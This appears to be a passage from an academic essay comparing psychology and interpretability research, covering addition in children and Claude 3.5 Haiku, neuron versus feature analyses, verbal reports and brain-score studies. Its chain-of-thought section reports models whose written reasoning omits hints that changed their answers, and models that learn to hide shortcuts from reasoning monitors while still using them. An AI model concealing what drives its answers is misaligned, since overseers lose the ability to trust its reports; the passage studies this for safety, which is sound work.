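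Robert Siegler showed in 1987 that such a good fit can mislead. The equation fitted children's average times well, but the children said they had counted up from the larger number on only 36 per cent of the problems. On the others they remembered the answer, counted from one, guessed, or broke the problem into easier ones. To explain how children choose a strategy, Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed that a child gives a remembered answer if it is strongly enough associated with the problem, and otherwise uses a slower method such as counting. This functional analysis explains why the same child may remember the answer to 2 + 2 but count to solve 3 + 6.

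With larger numbers, people take longer when they have to carry, and they sometimes forget to carry, answering 85 for 36 + 59. They also seem to check answers using rough size and simple properties of numbers. They reject 3 + 4 = 19 faster than 3 + 4 = 9, and they reject a wrong answer faster if it is odd when it should be even.

The closest human parallel to Haiku's two pathways comes from people with brain damage. In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man who could not tell that 2 + 2 = 5 was wrong but rejected 2 + 2 = 9. In 2003 Cathy Lemer and colleagues compared a patient who had more trouble with approximation with another who had more trouble with exact facts. The two abilities probably depend on partly different systems, since greater difficulty could explain why exact arithmetic suffered more in some patients, but not why approximation suffered more in another.

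Researchers reason in the same way when they reverse one group of Haiku's features and find that the other pathway still works. But the two pathways do not divide the work as the human systems seem to. A person with intact exact arithmetic remembers that 2 + 2 is 4, and many psychologists think people store such facts in verbal form. Haiku's exact pathway supplies only the last digit. Without the approximate pathway, the model could compute that 36 + 59 ends in 5, but not whether the answer is 45 or 95. Patients who are poor at approximation do not usually fail in this way.

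### What a feature stands for

Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside the model (the vehicle) and for what that pattern represents (its content). Researchers can find a vehicle by looking for a pattern of activity that affects the output in a distinctive way, but they need a further argument to decide what its content is.

Ameisen and colleagues correctly identified a feature involved in addition but at first misinterpreted what it represented. When they had only examples from ordinary text, they thought the feature for 6 + 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 usually followed. They then plotted its activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers and saw that it responded to a 6 and a 9, rather than to every pair whose sum ends in 5. Addition is an unusually easy case because researchers can test every pair, whereas nobody can list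 every sentence that might activate a feature for harmful requests.

Even a complete list of the cases in which a feature is active may not settle what it represents. The feature for 6 + 9 could represent the two digits or the last digit of their sum, because both are present whenever it is active. How the rest of the network uses a feature can help to decide. When Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3 =", the features for 4 + 5 make the answer 9 more likely but also feed into later features that multiply by 3, so "say 9" would be too narrow a description of what they represent.

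Neuroscientists used sparse codes well before interpretability researchers did. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained one on small patches of nature photographs, using a loss similar in form to the autoencoder's. It learned short edges at particular places and angles, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. This match was striking because they had not trained the code on recordings from those cells. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations they want it to explain, so its good fit is less impressive and they rely more on interventions.

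Neuroscientists have also disagreed for decades about how much a single cell can represent. Davies and Khakzar compare the search for artificial neurons with a single meaning to the idea that the brain has a "gnostic cell" for each object. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues seemed to have found something close to a gnostic cell in a patient with epilepsy. The cell responded to pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to others. But it later also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her *Friends* co-star. The researchers argued that such cells probably respond to dozens of things, but an experimenter can show a patient only a few of them.

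### A return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on artificial neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce almost all of its behaviour on a grammar test, in which it chooses between forms such as "is" and "are". Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had measured the output of the feed-forward block, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together, which made the circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' best-known cases, in which Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas by first activating features for Texas. A few neurons in Llama have a similar role.

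Later that year Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata had worked with Chris Olah on the image network InceptionV1, and now thinks the two of them misread their main example of superposition. On this view, most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron extends its original job to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one includes.

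*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds "John" both for a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for a book of the Bible, the Gospel of John. Its activations alone would seem arbitrary. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

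Even if each neuron is readable, an explanation may need many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one model's "expert" blocks raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need when their loss is allowed to rise by the same percentage. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, but this was still about 286,000 neurons per token, compared with 14,000 for the smallest.

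The return to neurons weakens the main reason for using learned features, but it does not undermine the account of addition. In an earlier study of neurons, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", including rules about rough size and last digits. Ameisen and colleagues found much the same heuristics among their features, which suggests that the heuristics are not just a result of choosing to study neurons or features.

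### Whether there is one right set of parts

Learned features also depend on researchers' choices. With a larger dictionary of features, a general feature often splits into several specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, showed that larger autoencoders find features that smaller ones miss. They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder of the first, which broke many of its features into simpler ones. Features can also differ between autoencoders trained on the same data, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports, although earlier studies had found more stable results for autoencoders with the penalty described above.

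Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark describe a language model as representing numbers as points on a helix and rotating the helix to add them, much as one adds hours on a clock. Ameisen and colleagues think that this account and their own graph largely describe the same computation. However, some of their features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit the helix.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that the problem goes beyond autoencoders. They trained networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of A and B is true", using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. A network could compute this function as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Several circuits in the same network reproduced its behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm also passed the kind of test used in causal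 abstraction, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network. Large models do many more tasks, which should rule out some explanations, but they also have many more parts that could form alternatives.

A unique best circuit might also be impossible to find in practice. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search are intractable, including the search for the smallest circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the network's size. Trying every combination is impractical even for 90 attention heads, which have 2⁹⁰ subsets, or more than 10²⁷. Many approximate versions of the search are just as hard, but some more modest searches are easy. For example, if one removes components one at a time until the behaviour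 fails, the last circuit that worked contains at least one component that the behaviour depends on, though it may also contain some that could be removed. The intractability proofs concern the worst case, and the search may be much easier in a particular trained network.

Williams and colleagues respond to such worries by arguing that we should not expect a single correct decomposition. A biologist may treat a neuron's firing as one activity or explain it by the opening of ion channels. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and which is more useful depends on what the biologist wants to know. On this view, called explanatory pluralism, feature splitting looks like a change in the level of detail rather than a failure. Leask and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers might choose the size of an autoencoder to suit their task.

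Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) disagree in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network's own internal computation provides a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour, and that other explanations are faithful to the extent that their intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This standard would rule out an explanation that gets only the outputs right. It might still allow both a coarse and a fine description, since both could match the activations.

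Pluralism handles feature splitting better than it handles Méloux and colleagues' results. "This feature responds to sums" and "this feature responds to a 6 and a 9" can both be useful, at different levels of detail. But if two algorithms take different intermediate steps at the same level of detail, a pluralist still needs a reason to believe one over the other. New inputs or finer interventions might provide that reason, as the swap in the journal citation did for addition.

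The same difficulties apply to brains. Neuroscientists have less access to the system they study, so their experiments rule out fewer rival explanations. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach, and many very different versions produced nearly the same rhythm. Adolfi and colleagues' proofs cover only simple feed-forward networks, but a general method for finding circuits in brain-like networks would have to work on simple networks too, so it would face the same worst cases. Anatomy and evolution help neuroscientists narrow down the candidates somewhat. These objections therefore make explanations in both fields less certain, but they don't count against the continuity claim.

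### The same kind of explanation at different scales

The explanations of addition in people and in Haiku have the same form. In both cases, researchers divide the task into simpler operations, such as retrieving a fact and estimating a size, and describe how these produce an answer. For Haiku, they also identify parts of the model that carry out the operations, whereas the evidence from patients points only to large brain regions. The operations differ too, since people often count or carry digits and Haiku apparently does neither.

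The methods overlap less. Brain damage in people and interventions on a model can both show that one operation still works when another fails. But response times, which first suggested that children add by counting, have no direct equivalent in Haiku, because it uses the same number of layers to answer 2 + 2 as 36 + 59.

Researchers also hold explanations of models and of people to different standards, neither of which is simply stricter. Ameisen and colleagues expect an attribution graph to predict what happens when they change a feature, which no theory of human addition has to do in such detail. Psychologists expect a theory to explain why different people, or one person on different days, solve the same problem in different ways. This matters because, as Siegler found, an equation can fit an average well without describing most of the trials. An attribution graph describes a single prompt,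 so this problem with averages doesn't arise, but researchers then have to find out how far the graph applies to other prompts.

Psychologists study addition partly to improve teaching and to understand what brain damage does. Anthropic's interpretability team originally wanted a complete account of how models work. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now prioritizes research that can soon help with safety, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting problems that do not appear in its written reasoning.

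## Verbal reports: thinking aloud and written reasoning

Robert Siegler asked children how they had added two numbers. He had independent evidence for their answers, because their response times fitted the counting equation best on the problems where they said they had counted up. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's reports of their own thinking. The same question now applies to language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer.

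### A program built from one person's talk

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon explained problem solving by writing programs that go through the same steps as a person. To find the steps, they asked people to think aloud while they worked, and analysed the transcripts, or protocols. In their best-known protocol, a student has to replace each letter with a different digit so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT comes out right, given that D is 5. The student begins roughly like this:

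| What the student says, in brief | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each D is 5, so T is zero | Add up a column | T is 0, carry 1 |
| There is no other T, but there is another D | Look for a column with a known letter | The leftmost column may help |
| Two L's and the carried 1 make R | Add up a column | R is odd |
| R can be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but not 5 | List the digits that are still free | Four candidates for R |
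| R is odd and D is 5, so G is even | Add up a column | G is even, which is wrong |

The last step leaves out a possible carry from the next column. The student notices this and decides to forget about it for the moment. In the solution, 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, so G is 1.

Newell and Simon wrote such operations as rules of the form "if this is known, do that". One rule might be "if a letter's value has just become known, look for other columns containing that letter". They ran the program, compared its steps with the protocol, and changed the rules where the two differed. Because the program is meant to simulate this student and not just solve the puzzle, it should also make the student's mistake about G. The resulting program is a functional analysis that one can run. Its fit to the protocol is weak evidence by itself, since they adjusted the rules to achieve it. A better test is whether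 the same operations explain other people's protocols.

### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, do not assume that a report describes a person's thinking correctly. They treat it as behaviour, like a response time or an eye movement, which needs an explanation of its own. On their account, people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items. A report therefore deserves most trust under three conditions:

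- The person attended to the information while doing the task.
- They report it at the time, or so soon afterwards that it is still in short-term memory.
- The request does not make them explain, generalise or guess.

Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report getting 315 on the way to 765, because they had to hold 315 in mind. When they add 3 and 4, they can report only the 7, because they retrieve it from long-term memory in one step. People also stop noticing some steps with practice, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner.

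The wording of a question matters too. If an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything, so an unprompted mention of X is better evidence. When the conditions hold, reports can be very accurate. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

### Stockings and swinging cords

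In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected cases in which people confidently misreported the causes of their behaviour. In one of their own studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

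In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it, rather than by citing the word pairs.

An older experiment by Norman Maier suggests that even correct reports may be guesses. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. After Maier casually set one cord swinging, they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third credited the hint. Some people had first seen a different, useless hint, and all of them credited that one.

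Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. Their best evidence is that observers who had only read descriptions of the experiments gave much the same explanations as the participants. If participants had special knowledge of the causes, their reports should have been more accurate than the observers' guesses.

Ericsson and Simon reply that most of these questions break their conditions. The effect of position appears only when one compares many choices, so no individual shopper had it in mind to report. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article, similarly argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. People can be good at reporting their thoughts but poor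 at reporting what caused their choices, so the two positions are compatible.

### Hints that models do not mention

Researchers call a model's written reasoning its chain of thought, and ask whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drives the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a test similar to the stocking experiment, giving models prompts with a misleading feature, such as worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted toward those the feature suggested, but their written reasoning justified the answers without mentioning the feature.

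Later tests count how often this happens. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adapted a 2025 design by Yanda Chen and colleagues:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as an influence.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity was not the problem. Young gave 498 questions to 12 models with downloadable weights. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged 7,161 of them:

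faithfulness = acknowledged / influenced = 7,161 / 10,276 ≈ 69.7%

Rates of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across individual models, with no clear relation to model size. These figures depend heavily on the method used to identify acknowledgement. For the main results, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and passed only the remaining cases to three other models.

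| What the hint says | Acknowledged, main method | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

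It seems the models almost always mentioned the professor, but often without making clear that the professor's opinion had determined their answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, against 39 per cent in the earlier one, but this doesn't necessarily show an improvement, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion, and the model may have changed. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so a model whose answers varied from run to run might have switched for some reason other than the hint.

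*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even without artificial planted hints. Models sometimes gave the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that required opposite answers, and supported it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason also did this, but less often.

### Steps that the model reads back

A model's written steps differ from a person's spoken ones because each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the text can be part of the process it describes. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 45 by writing 315, then 450, and then adding them. If someone changes the 315 to 325 and the model answers 775, the written step helped produce the answer.

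Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. How much the answer depended on this reasoning varied by task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the right answer after such changes, in which case the altered steps were apparently not needed.

According to Ericsson and Simon, thinking aloud may slow people down slightly but does not change the course of their thinking. A model's written reasoning is more like long multiplication on paper, where people also read back what they have written. Models rely on the written text more than people do, because they compute each token with a fixed number of layers and need the text to continue long calculations. The hint tests provide limited evidence about written reasoning because they examine it where the model needs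 it least. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing any steps.

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps that it could later read back. It then said that it had carried the 1, which does not match the circuit it used. The researchers who traced the circuit suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing it. Ericsson and Simon describe a similar source of error in people, who may answer from general knowledge of how a task should be done. Haiku's description could be true of a person adding 36 and 59, and might be true of Haiku if it had written out those steps before answering.

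### Noticing an injected concept

If a model's explanation of itself can come entirely from human text, asking it about its internal states is not enough to show that it has access to them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore changed these states and checked whether the model's reports changed. Lindsey added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the residual stream and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The vector for "bread" is the model's activations when someone asks about bread minus its average activations for other words.

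At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. Injecting the vectors did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. But the model often added details that nobody could check, such as that the thought felt intrusive.

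In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, the model tended to say it had meant the word and give a reason. Its report evidently depended on those activations, but it was still wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

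Other researchers require privileged access, meaning that a model can report something about itself that an outsider could not work out from the same evidence. Nisbett and Wilson made the same comparison with their observers. One apparent success did not meet this standard. A model seemed able to report its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, but according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), its reports followed the style of the text it had written, which anyone could read, rather than the actual setting.

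*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a better study. The researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for each feature, then asked them in a separate conversation how much each feature mattered. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without the training. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from common sense. However, they might have learned their preferences as facts during training and recalled them without observing any decision. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems right.

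### How training changes the reports

Lindsey's result depends on the training a model receives after it learns to predict text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, before this later training, reported an injected thought in 42.3 per cent of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. The finished model made no false reports but detected only 10.8 per cent of injections at a moderate strength. When the researchers removed an internal direction associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8 per cent, and its false-report rate rose to 7.3 per cent. The later training had apparently stopped the false reports but also led the model to deny some injections it could detect.

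Training can also make written reasoning less informative. If a model is penalised when its reasoning reveals a shortcut, it may learn to hide the shortcut but keep taking it. Reasoning can also leave out shortcuts when training rewards only the answers. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning led models to use hints more, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time. People also learn which reasons sound acceptable, and Nisbett and Wilson think culture supplies many of the explanations people give. But developers can directly reward or penalise every line of a model's reasoning, and nobody can do that to a person's private thoughts.

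### Reports as evidence in the two fields

For verbal reports, the continuity claim holds best when applied to method. Researchers in both fields treat a report as data and check it against something else, such as response times, the effect of a hint or a change to the model's activations. They can check models more closely than people. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position affected the shoppers as a group, but not that it decided any one person's choice. Young could ask a model the same question with and without the hint, and the model had no memory of the first attempt.

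Explanations of people and models match only partly in form here, because a verbal report is evidence for an explanation rather than an explanation itself. Newell and Simon used think-aloud reports to build a program that reproduces a person's steps. Hint tests show that a hint influenced a model's answer and that the written reasoning left it out, but not how the model reached the answer.

Lindsey requires a model's report to change when the internal state changes, which psychologists can rarely test in people. But psychologists have a more developed theory of which reports to trust than exists for models. A reasonable first condition for trusting a model's written reasoning would be that changing a written step changes the answer.

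Research on people's verbal reports and research on models' written reasoning differ most in their aims. Newell and Simon wanted to know how people solve problems, and Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where people's explanations of themselves come from. Researchers who test written reasoning mostly want to know whether reading it would reveal that a model is about to do something harmful. The reasoning can serve that purpose even if it omits a great deal, as long as it includes the part about the harmful action.

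## Predicting brain activity with language models

Newell and Simon's program for the letter puzzle expressed a hypothesis about how one student solved it, so running the program tested the hypothesis. Cognitive scientists call this the simulative method. *Making sense of transformer success* treats comparisons between language models and brains as a modified version of this method, and the fifth step of the argument for the continuity claim depends on that treatment. But most of the studies it cites use a model to predict brain activity, and a successful prediction explains neither the model nor the brain unless researchers also know why the prediction succeeds.

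### Building a system to test a hypothesis

Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Simulations of Brain Language Processing using Neural Language Models*, illustrate the method with a robot. Lobsters find food by following the chemicals it releases into the water. In 2000 Frank Grasso and colleagues tested a simple account of how they do it:

1. Propose a mechanism. Receptors on each antenna drive the legs on the opposite side, more strongly the more chemical they detect, so the lobster turns towards the food.
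2. Build it. RoboLobster had a chemical sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the other side.
3. Compare behaviour. In a tank, the robot found the source of a chemical from 60 centimetres away but not from 100.
4. Explain any mismatch. The robot still failed from 100 centimetres after the researchers changed the distance between its sensors and its starting direction. They concluded that the trail is too scattered that far out to show which way to go.

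If the robot had succeeded, the researchers could have used it to predict what lobsters would do in new conditions. Its failure was useful too, because they knew what mechanism they had built and could work out where it went wrong. The failure also gave them a new hypothesis, that real lobsters can follow a trail only from nearby.

Language models do not fit this pattern, because their makers did not start from a proposed brain mechanism. *Brain-AI convergence* observes that neuroscientific theories of language did not inspire language AI, although language AI has since influenced neuroscience. A resemblance between a model and a brain therefore doesn't confirm a hypothesis the way a successful RoboLobster would have. Angius and colleagues add that researchers do not know how a trained model works either, so they cannot use it as an understood substitute for the brain. This is less true now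 that people have traced some circuits in language models, but the brain studies use the activity of whole layers, and nobody knows what most of that activity represents.

### How a brain score works

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Someone reads or listens to a text in the scanner, and the researchers run a model on the same text. For each voxel, they then look for the weighted sum of the model's activations x that best predicts its activity:

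p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k

The usual method, ridge regression, penalises large weights so that they don't fit the noise. Because blood flow responds slowly, researchers also include the activations from several seconds earlier. The brain score is the correlation between the prediction p and the measured activity y, on text that played no part in choosing the weights:

R = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

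Here p̄ and ȳ are averages. Suppose that a model has only two units, with fitted weights of 1 and 2, and that the new text covers four moments of a story:

| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted activity | Measured activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The averages are 2 and 3, so the top of the fraction is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the bottom is √(2 × 10) ≈ 4.47. The brain score is about 0.45. Its square is 0.2, so the prediction accounts for a fifth of the variation in the voxel's activity.

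Scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would score less than 1. To estimate how high a score could go, researchers predict one person's activity from the average activity of other people who read or heard the same text. This "noise ceiling" is only a rough guide, and models can exceed it. In one set of magnetic recordings, models scored 0.041, while predictions from other people's brain activity scored only 0.020.

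### What raises the score

That comparison comes from Caucheteux and King's *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022). They analysed recordings of 102 people reading isolated Dutch sentences, one word at a time. *Making sense of transformer success* gives the number as 204, which is the size of the whole dataset. Caucheteux and King trained 36 small transformer designs on Dutch Wikipedia and saved each at about 100 stages of training. On the fMRI recordings, the middle layers of a typical trained network scored 0.048 on average, against a ceiling of 0.060. These averages are low partly because they include many brain areas that hardly respond to language.

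In general, the better a network was at predicting words, the better its middle layers predicted brain activity (the correlation between the two was 0.81). But among networks trained to predict the next word, those that best predicted fMRI recordings were right about the next word only 32 per cent of the time. The most accurate, at 46 per cent, predicted the recordings less well. Caucheteux and King suspect that predicting words is only part of what the brain does with a sentence.

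In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) followed up this idea with recordings of 304 people listening to short stories, for 26 minutes each on average. They used GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. Its eighth layer reached a score of 0.23 in the best-predicted region, which is about 60 per cent of the ceiling there but accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the signal.

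The researchers then gave the regression GPT-2's activations for words that the listener had not yet heard. If the brain anticipates later words, these activations should help predict its current activity. Adding them raised brain scores by 23 per cent on average, and they helped most when they covered a seven-word span ending eight words (about three seconds) ahead. Frontal areas seemed to anticipate words further ahead than temporal areas did, but the difference between two typical areas was only about one word. But prediction may not explain such results. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth proposed in 2022 that training models on prediction leads them to discover features of language that are useful for many tasks, and that the brain may use the same features for reasons other than prediction.

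Larger models also predict brain activity better, up to a point. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used recordings of only three people, but each had listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. Scores rose by about 15 per cent between a model with 125 million parameters and one with 30 billion, then levelled off, probably because of the regression that predicts brain activity from the model's activations. Each activation enters the regression four times, at different delays, so the 30-billion-parameter model supplies 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 inputs and the next size up supplies 36,864. There were only about 33,000 moments of brain activity to fit, so the regression for the larger model has more weights than data points.

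*Making sense of transformer success* says this study found that "structural similarity" between transformers and the brain grows with model size. The study measured how well the models predicted brain activity, although Antonello and colleagues themselves hold that a model that predicts the brain well across many new stimuli must represent language in a similar way. Another of their results shows why a prediction score is a poor measure of similarity. When they fitted their smallest model to ten times as many stories, its score rose by 122 per cent, but only because the weights connecting the network to the brain had improved, and the network itself was exactly as similar to the brain as before.

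### Whether the brain can explain the model

The main example of co-simulation in Angius and colleagues' 2024 paper is the work of Caucheteux and colleagues. First, GPT-2 simulates the brain, because its activations predict activity in the voxels. Then, on this reading, the brain becomes a model of GPT-2. The cortex has a hierarchy, from areas that process sounds to areas that process meaning, and this suggests that a transformer's layers form a similar hierarchy. The study found some support for this, since activations from deeper layers best predicted activity in the higher areas.

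*Making sense of transformer success* supports the idea by pointing to the "perfect symmetry" of the formula for the brain score, in which either side could be a brain or a model. The correlation is symmetric, since swapping p and y leaves R unchanged, but the fitted weights are not. Suppose a model has two unrelated units and a voxel's activity exactly copies the first. The model predicts the voxel perfectly, with a score of 1. The voxel predicts the first unit perfectly and the second not at all, so its average score across the two units is 0.5. A model could therefore contain everything that a brain area represents and much more, and a high brain score would not reveal the excess.

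Caucheteux and colleagues fitted mappings only from GPT-2 to the brain, and they took their hypothesis from predictive coding, a theory about brains. To use the brain as a model of a transformer, researchers would have to fit a second set of weights, from voxels to units.

In vision research, the early layers of image networks best predict activity in early visual areas, and later layers best predict activity in later areas, which suggests that the two hierarchies correspond. Sexton and Love (2022) tested the opposite direction by translating recorded brain activity into a network's activations and checking whether the network could still categorise images. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues report in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that even activity from early visual areas supported categorisation only when it was fed into a high layer, so the match between early layers and early areas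 did not appear in this direction.

A weaker form of co-simulation is more convincing. Caucheteux and colleagues found that the brain seemed to look further ahead than GPT-2, so they trained GPT-2 to predict a representation of the word eight places ahead as well as the next word. This raised brain scores in some frontal and parietal areas by a little over 2 per cent. Brain data can therefore be a useful source of hypotheses about what a model lacks, but this result does not explain how GPT-2 does anything it can already do.

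### What a prediction leaves out

Philosophers often cite Ptolemy's astronomy to show that a model can predict without explaining, because it predicted the positions of the planets accurately even though it put the Earth at the centre. In 2011 David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a requirement for explanation that such models would fail. Under this requirement, as stated in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026), at least some of a model's variables must correspond to parts, activities or organisation in the target system, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations in that system.

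A brain score does not meet this requirement by itself. The regression may combine hundreds of units to predict one voxel, which contains very many neurons, and it doesn't show which part of the model corresponds to which part of the brain. Colaço and colleagues, including Craver, add that the fitted mapping can be as hard to understand as the network. Progress in interpretability would make the model clearer but might not clarify the mapping.

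Models may also predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with understanding language. Caucheteux and King found that untrained networks with random weights still scored 0.019, about two fifths of a trained network's score. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi and colleagues examined this kind of result using a well-known fMRI dataset in which people read short passages. They found that simple variables such as sentence length and position accounted for much of the models' success, and that information about syntax in context added little. A random network can carry information about length and position because neither depends on understanding the words.

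They also criticised the common practice of picking test moments at random. Brain activity changes slowly, so each test moment then has near-copies among the moments used for fitting. In 2025 Hadidi and colleagues extended this criticism, arguing that such methods create an illusion of similarity. Antonello and colleagues found a related problem in their own data. A model with a long context can encode that a story has only just begun, and the signal in some voxels drifts during the first minute or so of a scan. Together, these effects inflated some scores by up to 20 per cent until the researchers left out the first 100 seconds.

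These objections affect some results more than others. Two studies, one by Caucheteux and King and one by Caucheteux and colleagues, held out continuous stretches of text, which largely avoids the near-copies. Sentence length cannot explain why scores rose from 0.019 to 0.048 with training, because the sentences were the same throughout, so the rise must come from something the networks learned. Much of that may be the meanings of single words, since the middle layers scored only 0.010 to 0.016 higher than the word embeddings in the main language areas. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* recommends comparing networks that differ in a known way, as the training comparison does, to find out which features of a model matter.

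Another reply is that Kaplan and Craver ask for too direct a match. In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a looser requirement with two conditions. The model must take in the same kind of input as the target and predict its behaviour. Researchers must also be able to map the model onto a brain by the same sort of transformation that maps one person's brain onto another's. Brain scores come close to the second condition, because Caucheteux and King used the same kind of regression to predict a person's brain activity from a network and from other people's brain activity.

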